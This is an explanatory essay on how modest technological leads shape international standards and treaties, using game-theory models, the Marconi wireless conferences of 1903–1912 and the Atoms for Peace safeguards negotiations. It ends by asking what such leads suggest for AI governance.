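# How modest technological leads shape international rules and standards, and whether an AI lead could

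## How a technological lead can shape rules

Technologies that cross borders need common rules. Radio operators have to divide up the frequencies, and a telephone is of little use abroad if foreign networks cannot carry its calls. The country or company that got the technology working first is often in a good position to write those rules, even if its lead is small. A firm with a two-year head start may have its own design in daily use before negotiations over a standard begin, and a government with working equipment can propose a finished draft when other delegations have none.

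A technological leader can shape rules in four main ways. It can prevail in a standards body, an organisation in which governments, firms or engineers agree on technical specifications. Its design can become the default because most people already use it. It can attach conditions to the supply of something others want. Or it can set the agenda by deciding which questions and which draft others have to respond to.

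*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of artificial intelligence (AI) policy in Africa, puts the continent's share of the world's production of machine learning and large language models below 0.5 percent and notes that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Rules made elsewhere may therefore end up shaping African AI systems, and the study expects such arrangements to be hard to reverse once in place.

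### Modest leads, decisive leads and lock-in

A modest lead means being months or a few years ahead in a technology that rivals can follow, without the power to impose terms by force. By contrast, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a superiority that would let one actor dominate the rest of the world on its own, militarily and economically. Such an actor would not need to negotiate standards with others.

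People disagree about how easily a modest AI lead could become decisive. *The three main doctrines* describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that AI systems will at some point do AI research themselves, and that progress will then depend only on how good they are at it. Whoever gets there first, even by a little, would then pull away for good. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, also rejects the common view that close rivals rule out a decisive advantage, though he says he is arguing from analogy with historical cases. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disagrees, arguing that undermining a rival's nuclear deterrent may require a very large lead, which is hard to keep if well-resourced competitors can steal a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. If the dominance doctrine is right, bargaining over rules matters only for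 a short while; otherwise, the leader needs the others' consent, or at least their compliance.

The leader hopes to gain governance terms, meaning the rules, institutions, voting rights and obligations under which people develop and use a technology. Some of these are treaty clauses. Others are standards, which are shared technical specifications that let products from different makers work together or let buyers judge them by the same criteria. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) treats standards as instruments of governance in their own right. Standards are voluntary until a law or regulation adopts them, which legislators are doing more and more often.

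Terms are locked in when they persist because the drawbacks of abandoning them outweigh the benefits, even after the lead behind them has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) distinguishes lock-in from path dependence, the broader process by which past choices shape later ones. Lock-in refers to the difficulty of reversal. It usually results from sunk costs, the need to coordinate, organisational routines and governance arrangements, and often has little to do with technical superiority.

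### Agreeing on a rule, fighting over which one

In 1991 the political scientist Stephen Krasner looked at how states had settled the rules for broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite observation of the earth, and found that relative bargaining power decided their disputes. In communications, states mostly agreed that they wanted a common rule but disagreed about which one. Economists call this a dispute over the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Better information does not settle such a dispute. Most writers on international institutions at the time explained them as remedies for market failure, which let states cooperate for mutual gain when they lacked information or could not monitor one another. Krasner thought this explanation left out the disagreement over which rule to adopt.

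In a simple example, a leader and a follower can both adopt standard A, both adopt standard B, or run separate systems. The figures are each side's gains per year.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both use A | 3 | 2 |
| Both use B | 2 | 3 |
| Separate systems | 1 | 1 |

Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes, and Mattli and Büthe (2003) used it as one starting point in *Setting International Standards*. Both sides do better with either standard than with none. Each standard is worth 5 in total, so there is no engineering argument for one over the other. In the equilibrium where each side sometimes holds out and sometimes gives way, each insists on its own favourite two times in three. They then end up on separate systems five times in nine and average about 1.67 a year each, less than the 2 the follower would get by accepting A.

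A technological lead can determine which standard is adopted. If the leader has A running while B exists only on paper, the follower has to choose between joining A, which gives it 2 a year, and going alone, which gives it 1. It joins without being coerced and is better off than it would be alone, but it gets 1 a year less than it would have on B.

Not all of Krasner's cases follow this pattern. States had little conflict when they faced a pure coordination problem, as in allocating radio spectrum before the 1970s. When they disagreed on basic principles and power was very unequal, as in radio broadcasting and satellite observation, no common regime emerged and the stronger states did what they wanted. So a large enough advantage may lead to no rule, which suits a leader that doesn't want one.

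### When the old arrangement disappears

The follower in the table gains something by joining, but the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that followers may join an arrangement that leaves them worse off than before. In *Globalization and Political Conflict*, Gruber (2001) describes this using the idea of "go-it-alone power". If the winners from a new arrangement would benefit even if nobody else joined, they can go ahead without the others. The losers would prefer the situation before the arrangement existed, but the winners have removed that option, so the losers must choose between joining, which they dislike, and exclusion, which is worse.

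Suppose that before A existed, the follower shared a system with its neighbours that was worth 2.4 a year to it. The leader deploys A, the neighbours switch to it, and the old system's value to the follower falls to 1 a year because hardly anyone still uses it. Joining A is worth 2 a year, so the follower joins, but it is 0.4 a year worse off than before the leader deployed A.

Gruber's main trade example is the North American Free Trade Agreement. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber (1999) contends that the Mexican and Canadian governments intensely disliked the agreement but joined, without anyone bullying them, because they did not want to be left behind. In a later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, Gruber (2004) identifies two kinds of participant whose wishes count most when states design an institution: those least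 unhappy with having no institution, and those who can remove the old status quo as an option.

In the table above, the leader and the follower each earn only 1 if the follower stays out, so the leader can hardly threaten to proceed alone. It acquires go-it-alone power when enough third parties adopt A to make the system worthwhile without the follower. For technologies whose value lies in connections, a leader therefore probably needs early partners as well as early engineering. Scholars also disagree about the theory's scope. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with a new insight into why states join institutions but disputes his explanation of why institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

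### Standards bodies

By Büthe and Mattli's count, two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), produce about 80 percent of all international product standards. Firms comply with these standards voluntarily, but a World Trade Organization agreement obliges member states to base technical laws affecting market access on international standards whenever possible. A specification that a committee of engineers agrees on can therefore become part of the import rules of countries that had no one on the committee.

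An ISO or IEC standard passes through five formal stages. Members decide the scope and basic principles early and the details later, and they cannot reopen a settled point unless they reject the whole draft. Consensus means the absence of sustained opposition, and objections without a technical reason do not count. At the final vote, each country has one vote. Büthe and Mattli conclude that "you have to play to win". A delegation that first comments at the fourth stage has missed most of the important decisions.

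A technological leader has the experts to work on international standards and can pay for their travel, but these advantages may not be enough to make its own practices the starting point. Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain in 2001 and 2002 and received 1,385 responses. Initial proposals for international standards differed from American practice more often than from European practice. This is evidence against the idea that international standards simply reflect what the largest market or the biggest multinationals already do. Of the European respondents, 93 percent thought standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level, compared with 52 percent of the Americans.

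Their explanation is organisational. Several hundred American bodies write standards, compete with one another, earn part of their income by selling their documents, and share news of international projects only with members. A European country usually has a single national body built much like ISO itself, so European firms hear about new projects sooner and arrive with one position. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), by the same two scholars, compares product standards with accounting rules and reports that American interests tend to prevail in finance, where American institutions are the ones that can present a single position. That reversal is good evidence for their account, because the balance of economic power is the same in both fields.

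American standards groups complain that European countries vote as a bloc under the one-country-one-vote rule and impose their preferences on everyone else, according to the American Institute for Contemporary German Studies (AICGS, 2011). Bloc voting may well matter at the end of the process, but it hardly explains why the first proposals, drafted long before any vote, are already closer to European practice.

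The survey covered chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel. These are mostly mature industries, and a technical lead could matter more in a new one. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a technical lead alone is enough to prevail in a standards committee.

### Defaults and the cost of leaving

Specifications also become standards without any committee setting them. Büthe and Mattli give the Windows operating system and the Blu-ray disc format as examples of these de facto standards, and the internet's protocols spread in a similar way. Many of them spread through the network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

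*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models how this turns a small head start into a permanent one. Newcomers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Suppose half of them naturally prefer B and value it at 2 more than A, while each earlier user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, even the people who prefer B choose A, so everyone does from then on. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that with increasing returns the market always reaches such a point eventually. The order in which early users arrive can decide which technology wins, so the winner need not be the better one.

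Network effects work alongside switching costs, the one-off costs of leaving a system already in use. Farrell and Klemperer note in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) that firms compete hard for early customers, with introductory offers and low prices, because of the market power they will have later. A leader that gives its technology away at the start may therefore get to set the rules for the next decade.

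The terms of A can outlast the lead that produced them because switching costs money. In the earlier example, if the lead has gone some years later, the follower might be able to build its own network worth 2.5 a year, against the 2 it gets on A. Leaving would gain it 0.5 a year, so if new equipment and retraining cost 4, it would take eight years to recover the money. A follower that expects the whole technology to be obsolete in six years would stay. So would one that could earn more than 12.5 percent a year by investing the 4 elsewhere, since at that rate an extra 0.5 a year for ever is worth less than 4 today.

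Researchers disagree about how often technology lock-in occurs. Spulber treats it as an assertion that its supporters carry over from the theory of network externalities. Lock-in may also be weaker when the users are states, because governments can coordinate a switch at conferences more easily than scattered consumers can, and followers who leave together take much of the network with them. Switching costs also fall sharply when a new generation of technology means everyone has to buy new equipment anyway. Similarly, Krasner found that earlier institutional choices in communications did little to constrain states once new technologies gave some of them new interests and power.

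### Conditions on supply

A leader that makes something others need can attach supply conditions to it, which are obligations the buyer accepts in return for access, such as allowing inspections or promising not to resell. Marconi's wireless company attached conditions to its equipment in the early 1900s. How much the seller can demand depends on the buyer's outside option, meaning what the buyer gets if it refuses.

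*Changing the rules*, from the economics textbook CORE Econ, illustrates this with a firm and a worker in a company town. When the worker's prospects elsewhere improve, the firm has to offer a larger share of the gains from working together. The same reasoning applies to technology. If access to the leader's product is worth 10 to a buyer and the best substitute is worth 7, the buyer will accept conditions that cost it less than 3. If a rival then offers a substitute worth 9, that limit drops to 1.

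Supply conditions should therefore weaken faster than a default does as the lead shrinks. The exception is a buyer that signed a long contract or built its own industry around the supplied equipment, to which the eight-year calculation applies again.

### Writing the first draft

Whoever writes the proposal has an advantage even when everyone else is free to reject it. The standard model comes from Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 study of local public spending, *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. School districts in Oregon had to get voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit. The school board made one proposal, and if the voters turned it down, the legal limit applied. The model assumes that the proposer wants to spend as much as possible, knows the voters' preferences, and is the only one who can make a proposal.

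The argument also applies to a proposer that wants less of something. Suppose the possible rules lie on a line from 0 to 10. The proposer wants 0, perhaps because it is a leader that would like few obligations. The deciding voter, whose support makes a majority, wants 5 and accepts anything at least as close to 5 as the status quo. If the status quo is 8, which is 3 away, the voter will accept 2, so the proposer offers 2. If the status quo is 6, the voter will accept nothing below 4, so the proposer offers 4. If the status quo is 3, the proposer can gain nothing, because the voter rejects anything lower.

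Romer and Rosenthal's central result is that the worse the status quo is for voters, the more the proposer can extract. Having no rules for a new technology may be a very bad status quo for many states, and a leader's first draft should have the most influence in that situation.

In their model, the law fixes the fallback and the proposer cannot change it, but in Gruber's account leaders can. A leader that deploys its system widely enough to shift the fallback from 6 to 8 can then secure an outcome of 2 instead of 4, even though the voters and the voting rule are the same.

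In real committees, delegates propose amendments and rival texts, and a deciding voter who expects a better offer can hold out for 5. The outcomes of 2 and 4 are therefore best read as the most that control of the agenda can achieve. Another 1978 study, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, found that control of the agenda alone seems to be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, but it did not establish the limits of those circumstances.

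### Four questions for any case

How much a modest lead is worth remains an empirical matter, and four questions allow a comparison between one technology and another.

A leader's influence over rules depends at least as much on whether its rivals have a working alternative as on how many years ahead it is. A one-year lead over rivals with no alternative gives more influence than a two-year lead over rivals that have one.

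A technological lead often shapes rules through more than one channel. A leader that fails to persuade a standards committee may still succeed because its product is widely used.

A leader's influence on a rule is the difference between the terms adopted and those the other states would have chosen without the leader. A rule that every state wanted anyway is not evidence of influence, even if the leader wrote all of it.

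Krasner's findings suggest that the terms set by a leader change when power shifts, while the economics of switching costs suggests that they can outlast the lead for as long as leaving is expensive. The parties can also include a renegotiation clause, which commits them to reopening the initial terms by a set date. A follower that expects to catch up has good reason to ask for one before it joins.

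## Marconi's wireless company and the Berlin conferences

Wireless telegraphy carries Morse code by radio waves. Around 1900 its main commercial use was at sea, because cables could not connect to moving ships. Guglielmo Marconi, an Italian inventor who had moved to England in 1896, ran the leading company. It tried to turn its head start into lasting control of the business by refusing to exchange messages with anyone who used another maker's equipment. Most maritime governments objected, and between 1903 and 1912 they negotiated a rule that ended the practice.

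### A lead in stations

Marconi's company equipped its first large liner in 1900 and several more in 1901, according to the *Testimony of Guglielmo Marconi* to the British inquiry into the loss of the Titanic. Rivals' equipment was not far behind. Waterbury (1903), in *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy*, listed competing manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and put the practical range of ship sets at 30 to 40 miles, whatever the makers advertised. The US Navy bought six rival makes for trials and ordered 45 more sets of the best, the German Slaby-Arco. Marconi's company declined to take part, so the trials could not show whether its sets were better. The company was probably ahead over very long distances.

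The company's larger lead was in its network. Most rivals only sold apparatus, while Marconi's company also ran coast stations. In 1901 it signed an agreement with Lloyd's, the London insurance market, whose signal stations reported the movements of ships. Marine Review's *Marconi's Agreement with Lloyds* (1901) reports that for 14 years Lloyd's would use no other wireless system and its stations would exchange messages only with ships that carried the company's apparatus.

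This policy of non-intercommunication limited the network effect to the company's own customers. Suppose a route has ten coast stations, eight of them Marconi's and two belonging to rivals who answer everyone. A ship with a Marconi set can reach all ten, and a ship with a rival's set only two. Shipowners will choose Marconi even if its set costs more or works slightly worse, and each new Marconi ship gives the operator of the next coast station a reason to choose Marconi too. If every station has to answer every ship, both sets reach all ten stations and shipowners can compare them on price and quality.

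The company also had a legal reason to refuse. One of its officials told the New York Times (1904) that recognising other systems would damage the patent cases it was fighting. The British government's law officers partly agreed. They advised, in an opinion held in the Public Record Office, that the company would weaken its position in court by exchanging messages with apparatus it accused of infringing its patents, unless a government made the exchange compulsory and the company sued promptly. A compulsory rule would therefore remove one of the company's better arguments against opening its stations.

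### Why Italy and Britain took the company's side

Italy had a 14-year contract with the company covering all government departments. The contract also obliged it to keep the details of the installations secret.

*Beyond Marconi* (Bruton, 2012) finds that the British Admiralty signed a contract containing a non-intercommunication clause, with an exception for emergencies, on 24 July 1903, less than two weeks before the first Berlin conference. The Post Office and the other departments thought Germany's proposals were in the public interest. Bruton argues that historians have been wrong to treat the British delegates as defenders of the company, because the delegates said they were worried about the youth of the technology, the lack of a British law on wireless and the security of military messages. But Cuthbert Hall, who ran the company's business, wrote to Marconi in September 1903 that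 the Admiralty agreement "is having its effect". Hall had an interest in thinking so, but the contract probably did matter, because the Admiralty was the one department that had not endorsed the German proposals.

### The 1903 conference

A voyage by Prince Henry of Prussia, the brother of Kaiser Wilhelm II, turned the dispute into a diplomatic one. He sailed home from the United States on a German liner with Slaby-Arco wireless equipment. By Waterbury's account, the Marconi station near the Isle of Wight began to communicate with the ship, but its operators refused to take a message when they noticed that the ship was using a rival's equipment. The Kaiser then called a conference.

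Delegates from Germany, Austria, Hungary, Spain, the United States, France, Britain, Italy and Russia met in Berlin from 4 to 13 August 1903. The minutes, *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy*, are in the archives of the International Telecommunication Union, now the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Germany had prepared the proposals, and a German official, Reinhold Sydow, chaired the conference. Sydow said that the Lloyd's stations were already ignoring calls from ships with other systems. He argued that wireless was too new to grant one system superiority over the rest, and that only free competition would improve it. Germany also had a commercial interest, because its leading makers had just combined into a single firm, Telefunken, to compete with Marconi.

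Luigi Solari, an Italian naval lieutenant and a friend of Marconi, replied that different systems could not communicate reliably. He proposed that every country temporarily adopt whichever system was best. He said he had no fixed preference, then added that he had received more than 2,000 words by Marconi apparatus from 4,000 kilometres away. Another Italian delegate suggested admitting only systems that met a standard of range and reliability, with an international commission to judge them. The French delegate, Bordelongue, asked who would decide whether a system worked well, and thought a commission would be an unnecessary complication.

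John Lamb, who led the British delegation, questioned whether the proposal was fair. Private companies had built stations at great expense, and the conference was proposing to open those stations to competitors who had spent much less. He suggested a higher charge for messages exchanged with a rival's ships. Bordelongue answered that governments should act early, because the longer they waited, the more private interests they would injure.

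Seven delegations signed the final protocol, a non-binding basis for a later treaty. Its terms required coast stations to exchange telegrams with ships at sea "without distinction as to the systems of wireless telegraphy" the ships used, and governments to publish technical information that would help stations communicate. They also gave distress calls priority. Britain and Italy attached separate declarations of reservation. The protocol did not require ships to answer other ships, a rule that the German and American delegates thought impractical to enforce.

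### The 1906 convention

Germany planned the full conference for 1904, but postponements requested by Britain and others, and then the Russo-Japanese War, delayed it until October 1906. In the meantime, a 1904 act gave Britain the legal power it had lacked by putting wireless within the United Kingdom under the Postmaster-General's control. The company also agreed with the government to exchange messages with other systems if required. In return, it could collect an extra charge on each such message for seven years, up to the coast station's normal rate.

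Twenty-seven states signed the convention on 3 November 1906. Tower (1906), one of the American delegates, reported the negotiations to Washington in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*. Article 3 bound coast stations and ships to exchange telegrams whatever system each used. Its supporters had to answer the claim that different systems could not work together. The Americans had evidence that they could, because their navy had used eight systems in its coast and ship stations over three years and was satisfied with the results. The conference adopted the article unaltered.

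Britain's delegates had instructions to reject intercommunication unless they obtained adequate securities for the country's naval and commercial interests, as the Postmaster-General, Sydney Buxton, told Parliament according to Hansard (1906), the official record of its debates. They got several concessions:

- A government could exempt particular coast stations from Article 3 if it opened others in the same area that served every ship. Eighteen of the 27 states declared that they would not use this right.
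- Naval and military stations were outside the convention, except for the rules on interference and distress calls.
- A station could offer a limited service if the limit depended on something other than the system in use.
- Inventors could introduce a new system that was unable to communicate with others, but only if this followed from its nature and not from devices added to block communication.
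- Any state could leave with one year's notice.

Italy signed on the condition that it would not ratify until its Marconi contracts expired or it could negotiate an earlier date.

Britain failed to get an international surcharge on messages between different systems. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes the proposal as an attempt to make the other states help pay whatever Britain might owe the Marconi company. The British delegation lost much of its following because of the defeat, just before the hardest vote, on whether ships had to answer other ships.

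The Americans had opposed such a rule in 1903, but they now insisted on it. Among the cases they cited was that of the Vaterland, a steamer with Marconi equipment that had refused to give information to a government vessel searching for a derelict, an abandoned ship that others might strike. The British said they would fight the proposal "tooth and nail", then offered to accept it only for messages about saving life and property. The Americans refused the compromise and won the vote. To keep Britain in the convention, the conference moved the rule into a separate agreement, which 21 states signed. Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not (US Navy Department, *International Wireless Telegraph Convention*, 1907).

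### Ratification and the London conference

In Britain a parliamentary committee examined the convention in 1907 and was sharply divided over it. Opponents then forced a debate in the House of Commons (Hansard, 1907). The member who opened it said that British delegates had admitted under questioning that foreign ships would remove their Marconi sets. If so, much of the company's foreign business depended on its refusal to deal with rivals. The member also doubted that Britain could use its right to withdraw, because nobody could restore the old arrangement once stations had opened, so the new rule might create its own lock-in.

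The Admiralty had by then come to support ratification. In October 1906, a newspaper report in Papers Past had described it as unwilling to give up the "immense advantage" of the Marconi system. At the Colonial Conference of 1907, according to a record in the National Library of New Zealand, Buxton said the Admiralty thought that failing to ratify the convention would be a very serious matter. The Admiralty had secured the amendments it wanted. The government decided to ratify that July, and the convention took effect a year later.

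The United States, which had pushed hardest for the open rule, did not ratify until 1912. Wireless companies, including Marconi's American subsidiary and one of its rivals, told the Senate that the treaty would damage their patents and businesses, and the Senate shelved it in 1908. The convention worked without American ratification because the European states alone accounted for most of the coasts and ships concerned.

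The next conference met in London in June 1912, seven weeks after the Titanic sank. It put the ship-to-ship duty into Article 3 of the main convention, so a state could no longer accept one duty without the other. Britain and Italy signed. Marconi testified in London the same month that his company's regulations applied only where they did not conflict with the Berlin ones. SOS had also replaced the company's distress call, CQD, though he thought CQD was just as good.

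### What defeated the closed system

An obligation to answer other systems could have a practical effect only if Marconi's rivals also had working equipment. They had been selling it since before 1903, but the Marconi stations still refused to answer their customers, so competition alone had not opened the network.

Government control of the coasts was probably the decisive factor. A coast station needs land, permission to operate and a connection to the telegraph lines, and most European states ran the telegraph themselves. The convention used this control by obliging each state to impose the rules on the private companies it authorised. American officials had already used the same power on a small scale. *Wireless Telegraphy*, the report of a US government board, records that they withdrew permission for the Marconi company's stations on two lightships off Nantucket because the company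 would not accept messages from other systems. In Gruber's terms, the company lacked go-it-alone power because it could not serve the Atlantic from British and Italian soil alone.

The safety argument mattered most for communication between ships, where no government controlled the territory. The Italian delegates said they sympathised with the American proposal and that only their contracts prevented them from supporting it. But safety did not strictly require an open commercial service. The company's regulations told operators to give distress calls from other systems the same attention as their own, and Britain had offered to guarantee safety messages. American officials replied, with some justification, that the receiving operator would still decide what was urgent. A warning about a derelict, for example, is not a distress call. The safety argument still did not persuade the Senate in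 1908, which suggests that it had less influence than the control of licences.

Howeth and Tower both give the American delegation most of the credit. Howeth's explanation is that the United States neither ran a telegraph system nor had exclusive contracts to protect. That is plausible for the ship-to-ship rule, but Germany wrote the first draft of the coast-station rule and had a majority for it in 1903.

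### What the lead still earned

The company operated a closed system for about seven years, from the Lloyd's agreement of 1901 to July 1908, half of the 14 years in the contract. Its head start also helped Britain obtain the exemptions in the convention, but these were of little use to the company. In 1909 it sold its British ship-to-shore stations to the Post Office, which opened them to all ships. Hansard (1909) gives the price as £15,000, which also covered free use of the company's patents for 14 years for specified purposes, mainly communication with ships. Lloyd's and the company cancelled their agreement. The price was only 2 percent of the £750,000 at which a supporter of the company had put its capital two years earlier, although that capital also paid for other parts of the business.

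The company kept its long-distance stations at Poldhu and Clifden, which served the American route, and continued to supply ships. It owned the Titanic's wireless set. The Marconigraph (1911), the company's magazine, reported that an English court had upheld one of Marconi's main patents that year.

Its largest contract was with the British government, for a chain of stations across the empire. Marconi told the United States Senate Inquiry into the Titanic disaster that the government would pay his company 10 percent of each station's receipts for 28 years, but could stop after 18 if it no longer used his patents. Hansard's *Imperial Wireless Chain* (1913) records that the government put a revised agreement before the Commons in August 1913.

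## Atoms for Peace and the nuclear safeguards system

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it to other countries for peaceful uses. The campaign that followed, Atoms for Peace, ended an American policy of secrecy. The United States began to supply nuclear fuel, reactors and training to countries that promised not to make weapons with them and agreed to inspections. Some of these goods had no other supplier in the West, whereas Marconi's company had attached conditions to equipment that its rivals could also make. The inspections grew into the international system of nuclear safeguards, which still operates even though the United States has lost most of its market share.

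### A monopoly in fuel, a smaller lead in the rest

The United States was only a few years ahead in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, although the American stockpile was much larger. The United States had hardly any lead in nuclear power stations. American officials did not expect their reactors to produce competitive electricity for a decade or more, and the Soviet Union and Britain both fed nuclear power into their grids before the first full-scale American plant opened in 1957.

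The United States had far more than a modest lead in enriched uranium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. American reactors needed fuel enriched to a few percent, while bombs need about 90 percent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries*, the US government was the only supplier of enriched uranium outside the communist bloc until European plants opened in the late 1970s. For over 20 years, a Western country that bought an American reactor had no other Western source of fuel for it. Its alternative was a reactor that ran on natural uranium, which Canada, Britain and France all knew how to build.

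In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to manage nuclear activities everywhere, with sanctions that no state could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to freeze the American advantage, and the negotiations broke down.

By 1953 the American advantage was shrinking. *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, a history from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, attributes Eisenhower's change of policy largely to Soviet progress. The Soviet Union would soon be able to help other countries with peaceful nuclear technology. American officials feared a propaganda defeat in the developing world if their own exports remained illegal, so they offered access to American technology while such access was still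 scarce.

### Fuel and reactors in return for promises

A 1946 law had banned exports of nuclear material, equipment and technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed them if the buyer's government first signed an agreement under Section 123 of the Act. *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Nephew, 2020) sets out the original terms. The buyer had to guarantee that it would maintain the agreed safeguards, would not use the material for weapons or any other military purpose, and would not pass it on except as the agreement allowed. Congress had 30 days to examine each agreement but did not have to vote on it.

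The United States soon had such agreements with more than two dozen countries. Its policy "ordinarily" required buyers to send used fuel back to American plants for reprocessing, the chemical treatment that separates out plutonium, which can be used in bombs. Buyers also had to account for their material, admit inspectors and eventually accept inspection by the new international agency. A reactor needs fresh fuel throughout its life, so a customer that broke its promises could be left with a power station it could not run. An exported AI chip, by contrast, keeps working without the seller.

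The 1955 agreements between the United States and Canada imposed unequal obligations. Canada promised to use American nuclear supplies only for peaceful purposes, but the United States remained free to use Canadian supplies in weapons. Canada may not have felt cheated, because it regarded supplying the American weapons programme as a contribution to its own defence.

American officials also worked to increase demand. They trained foreign scientists at a new school at the Argonne laboratory and declassified hundreds of studies. Their exhibit at the 1955 New Delhi trade fair, with a reactor diagram 30 feet high, drew nearly two million Indians.

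### Drafting the agency's statute

In March 1954 the United States gave the Soviet government an outline of what became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Soviets replied that the great powers must first renounce the use of nuclear weapons. In July the United States answered that it felt free to proceed with other interested countries, according to the U.S. State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), an internal account of the talks. This resembles Gruber's go-it-alone power, because the United States and the Western uranium producers could run a supply agency by themselves. The Soviet Union dropped its precondition in November 1954 and offered 50 kilograms of fissionable material the following July. It did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear energy around the world, and staying out would have made that more likely.

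Eight states prepared the first draft. The United States, Britain and Canada wrote the text, and Australia, Belgium, France, Portugal and South Africa commented on it. All eight had advanced nuclear programmes or uranium. American officials considered adding India and Brazil, which they knew would win the draft more support, but they thought eight was already a large number for drafting. They also considered weighting votes by each country's contribution, but experts advised that contributions would be too hard to value.

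Many governments objected to this procedure at the United Nations. In *Atoms for Peace*, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both worked on the American side of the negotiations, quote an Indonesian delegate who warned against repeating the industrial revolution's division between "haves" and "have-nots". In October 1955 the United States invited the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil to join the talks, partly to stop the Soviet Union from calling a meeting of its own.

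The twelve states met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. Wadsworth (1956), in *Report of the Chairman United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting*, told the Secretary of State that the Americans had opened with a comprehensive revision of the draft, which largely served as the basis for the talks. The delegations adopted most provisions unanimously, but on a few important ones the vote was usually nine to three, with India, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union in the minority.

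Wadsworth's main concession was on the size and membership of the Board of Governors, which would make most of the decisions. The Americans had wanted a small board, mainly of countries that contributed material or expertise. They accepted 23 members under an Indian formula that gave more weight to geography, after securing two additional seats that they expected a Western European and a Latin American country to fill. Wadsworth calculated that at least 13 of the 23 would side with the United States on important questions, so the concession probably did little to reduce American influence.

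Wadsworth also refused to say how much uranium the United States would contribute when India's delegate openly challenged it to do so, because he wanted to preserve bargaining power while India was resisting the safeguards. He advised announcing a substantial amount at the final conference. Eighty-two states attended that conference in the autumn of 1956 and adopted about half of the amendments that came to a vote, including several that strengthened the General Conference, where every member has a seat. Seventy states signed the statute on 26 October, and Eisenhower offered the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, a hundred times what the Soviet Union had offered in 1955.

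Romer and Rosenthal's agenda-setter model fits the first stage of these talks better than the last, because eight like-minded states controlled the text at first. From late 1955 other governments could propose whatever they liked, but by then the Soviet Union had accepted the American-sponsored draft as a basis for negotiation. It was asking for changes to that draft and had no rival text under discussion.

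### Article XII and its opponents

The safeguards in Article XII of the statute let the agency examine the design of a reactor, require operating records and approve the method of reprocessing. Its inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data", and the agency can stop its help and ask for its material back if a country breaks the rules. These powers apply only to projects that the agency assists or that the governments concerned ask it to inspect. The Americans accepted almost no obligations. Wadsworth noted that the statute did not commit the supplier countries to provide material, put their bilateral deals under the agency or admit inspectors. They only had to pay a small share of the budget.

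India opposed the article because it wanted the right of inspection to come from an agreement with each recipient country, not from the statute. Wadsworth thought this would weaken the agency's bargaining position, since each recipient could then haggle over what the inspectors were allowed to do. India also objected to accounting for natural uranium and thorium, and to the agency's right to take plutonium that a country had produced but did not need for approved projects. Indian delegates said a country should be able to store such material on its own territory, subject only to accounting checks.

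The Soviet Union had six reservations of its own, and India supported most of them. The Soviet delegates wanted a board seat for communist China and a clause requiring the agency to respect the sovereign rights of states, which the Americans feared would severely limit the agency's powers. The Soviet delegates still voted for the text as a whole.

The final statute partly accommodated India on plutonium. A country may keep what it needs for research and for reactors it is running or building. It must deposit only the surplus with the agency, which has to return it on request when the country has a peaceful use for it. American influence is easiest to see in this article, because the opposition was open and the result was close to the American text. Without the United States, the statute would probably have had much weaker inspection rights.

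### Competing suppliers and the Kennedy debate

The agency opened in 1957 with the powers in Article XII but no detailed rules for using them. It also had few customers, because most countries that wanted uranium or a reactor could get it directly from the United States or another supplier, often on easier terms.

The United States spent several years trying to get all Western suppliers to demand similar safeguards, but it had trouble even with friendly countries. In 1957 France offered to accept Canadian controls on natural uranium if Canada charged less than the price of uranium without controls, in effect asking for compensation for the inconvenience of inspection. Canada refused. South Africa opposed any safeguards on exports of natural uranium. The suppliers also disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be, and agreed on a common position only after considering wider international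 opinion, which was less strict.

The United States undermined its own case in 1958 by agreeing to let Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community of six Western European states, inspect its own members in place of American or IAEA inspectors. Sterling Cole, the former American congressman who ran the IAEA, protested to Eisenhower, but the administration cared more about European integration. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001) includes both the bilateral agreements and Euratom in its account of how states weakened global controls.

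The IAEA adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, but it gave suppliers and buyers their first common standard. The United States could now ask its customers to accept international inspectors in place of American ones.

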